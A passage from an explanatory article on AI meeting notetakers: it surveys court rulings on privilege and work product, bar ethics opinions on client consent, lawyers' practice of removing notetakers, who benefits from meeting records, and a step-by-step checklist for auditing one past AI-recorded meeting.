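Two other decisions from early 2026 favour people who use AI. In Michigan, Judge Gershwin Drain refused to make a woman representing herself hand over her ChatGPT records. In Colorado, a magistrate judge held that passing information through an AI service doesn't by itself remove protection. Both cases concerned work product, a separate protection for material prepared for a lawsuit, so they offer little help to someone who records an ordinary meeting.

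Coopers' *Move Fast and Break Evidence* argues that on a confidential call with a client, the AI is a scribe rather than a third party. This argument, like the tape-recorder comparison in the extension test, is much weaker if the vendor trains on the conversation. If the call is with a witness or a doctor, however, Coopers expects that opponents may well obtain the transcript.

Even if Ana's company lawyer had joined the six-person call, the conversation probably wouldn't have been privileged, because people from other companies were listening. The vendor would therefore hardly have mattered. Automatic sharing can cause a similar problem after an internal call by sending the lawyer's advice to everyone on the invitation.

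### What bar associations advise

In December 2025, the New York City Bar's ethics committee concluded that lawyers must notify clients and get their consent whenever an AI records their calls, although New York's recording law requires only one party's agreement. Ezel's *NYC Bar Formal Opinion 2025-6*, a summary of the opinion, explains that a lawyer's own notes don't begin with a recording and a transcript, and that people speak differently when they know someone is making a verbatim record. The duty applies even if the audio is later deleted.

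Under the same opinion, the lawyer must check an AI transcript or summary independently before relying on it. Firms should set a retention policy, tell clients about it and follow it. The opinion is only advisory, but 2Civility, a site for Illinois lawyers, considers the opinion's ban on secret recording consistent with Illinois's own rules.

Lawyers have less control when the client brings the notetaker. The committee suggests asking the client not to record, or agreeing in the retainer that an AI record won't be conclusive against the lawyer in a dispute unless the client promptly shared it for review. The lawyer should also warn the client about the risk to privilege, though none of these steps prevents a client from recording secretly.

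Proler, writing for Bloomberg Law, warns that some courts have punished lawyers for recording even where ethics opinions allowed it. His proposed safeguards include a roll call for consent and a procedure for people who later change their minds.

Other lawyers prefer to remove the AI. According to PYMNTS, The New York Times reported in May 2026 that corporate lawyers had begun removing notetakers before meetings start. Justin Daniels, a corporate lawyer in Atlanta, told Bussewitz that he won't discuss anything substantive until the notetaker is off. Lawyers quoted in the ABA Journal's *Use humans, not AI, to take meeting notes, attorneys say* object that AI has no discretion and transcribes everything, including jokes and inaccurate statements.

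A participant who wants an AI notetaker removed can offer to take notes and share a recap, as the Michigan lawyer Chris Pluymers suggests. Amy Dufrane of HRCI recommends blaming company policy, so that a salesperson doesn't have to be the "bad guy". But removing the bot doesn't rule out other recorders. The North Carolina Bar Association's *AI in Client Meetings* (2026) mentions notetakers built into pens and lapel buttons.

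Lawyers who defend companies have good reasons to want fewer records, but their clients' employees and customers may not share those reasons. Handwritten notes can also end up in discovery, and their main advantage for the company is that they contain less.

### Who needs a record

Recordings most obviously help colleagues who missed the meeting. Houtti and colleagues expect them to matter more to people, most often women, who need flexible hours because of heavy duties at home. They also think replaying a recording helps people with dyslexia or ADHD. But if nobody watches the recordings, as several of their interviewees assumed, then some people felt inhibited in the meeting and nobody benefited.

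Captions matter most to deaf colleagues during the meeting, and a platform can show them without saving them. Some deaf colleagues will still need the transcript afterwards, because it is hard to take notes while reading captions or watching an interpreter. An organisation can give them the transcript for a limited time without sending it to everyone invited.

A record also helps people when others dispute their account, as Waninger's case shows. Even in the part of a dismissal meeting that the employee attends, three managers may remember events differently from the employee. A company that keeps AI out of such meetings could have both sides approve written notes before the call ends. A lawyer may benefit too, since the New York committee observed that a recording can support someone who says they acted on legal advice.

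### Auditing one past meeting

The audit works best on a meeting picked at random from those in which an AI was running. The meeting should be older than the retention period, for example six weeks old if the limit is 30 days. A meeting with a phone caller, a latecomer and an outside guest will test the most steps. Someone other than the host should do the audit and accept only evidence from the time of the meeting, because a policy document shows what the organisation intended rather than what happened on the call.

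| Step | What to check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | It named the AI and explained how to object | The invitation as sent, with its date |
| Vendor | The contract limited training and retention on that day | The signed terms and a dated record of the settings |
| Start | Everyone, including phone callers, got the notice before capture began | The notice's wording, and its time beside the time the AI started |
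| Agreement | Each person answered | Emailed replies, a consent log or a dated list of spoken answers; "auto consent" doesn't count |
| Refusals | The host acted on every objection | A log showing when the AI stopped, or the human notes that replaced it |
| Other tools | The host asked whether anyone else was recording | The host's note of the answers |
| Late arrivals | Each one got the notice before speaking | Join times beside the times of the notices |
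| Departures | The AI stopped when the account holder left, or the others agreed to continue | Leave times beside the time the AI stopped |
| Review | Someone who attended checked the summary before it went out | The draft, the corrected version and their dates |
| Distribution | Only the promised recipients got it | The sharing list and the email log |
| Corrections and requests | Participants, including those without accounts, got an answer | The requests and dated replies |
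| Deletion | Audio, transcript and copies were gone on time | The vendor's deletion log, and a search of inboxes, chats and shared folders |
| Legal hold | Deletion stopped if a dispute was likely | A dated instruction to keep the record |

The auditor should mark a step without evidence as failed, even if the host remembers doing it. Writing a consent record six weeks later does not make up for missing consent. The organisation can still tell people that it recorded them, offer to delete any material it still has, and ask recipients to delete their copies. If a dispute is already likely, it should get legal advice before deleting anything.
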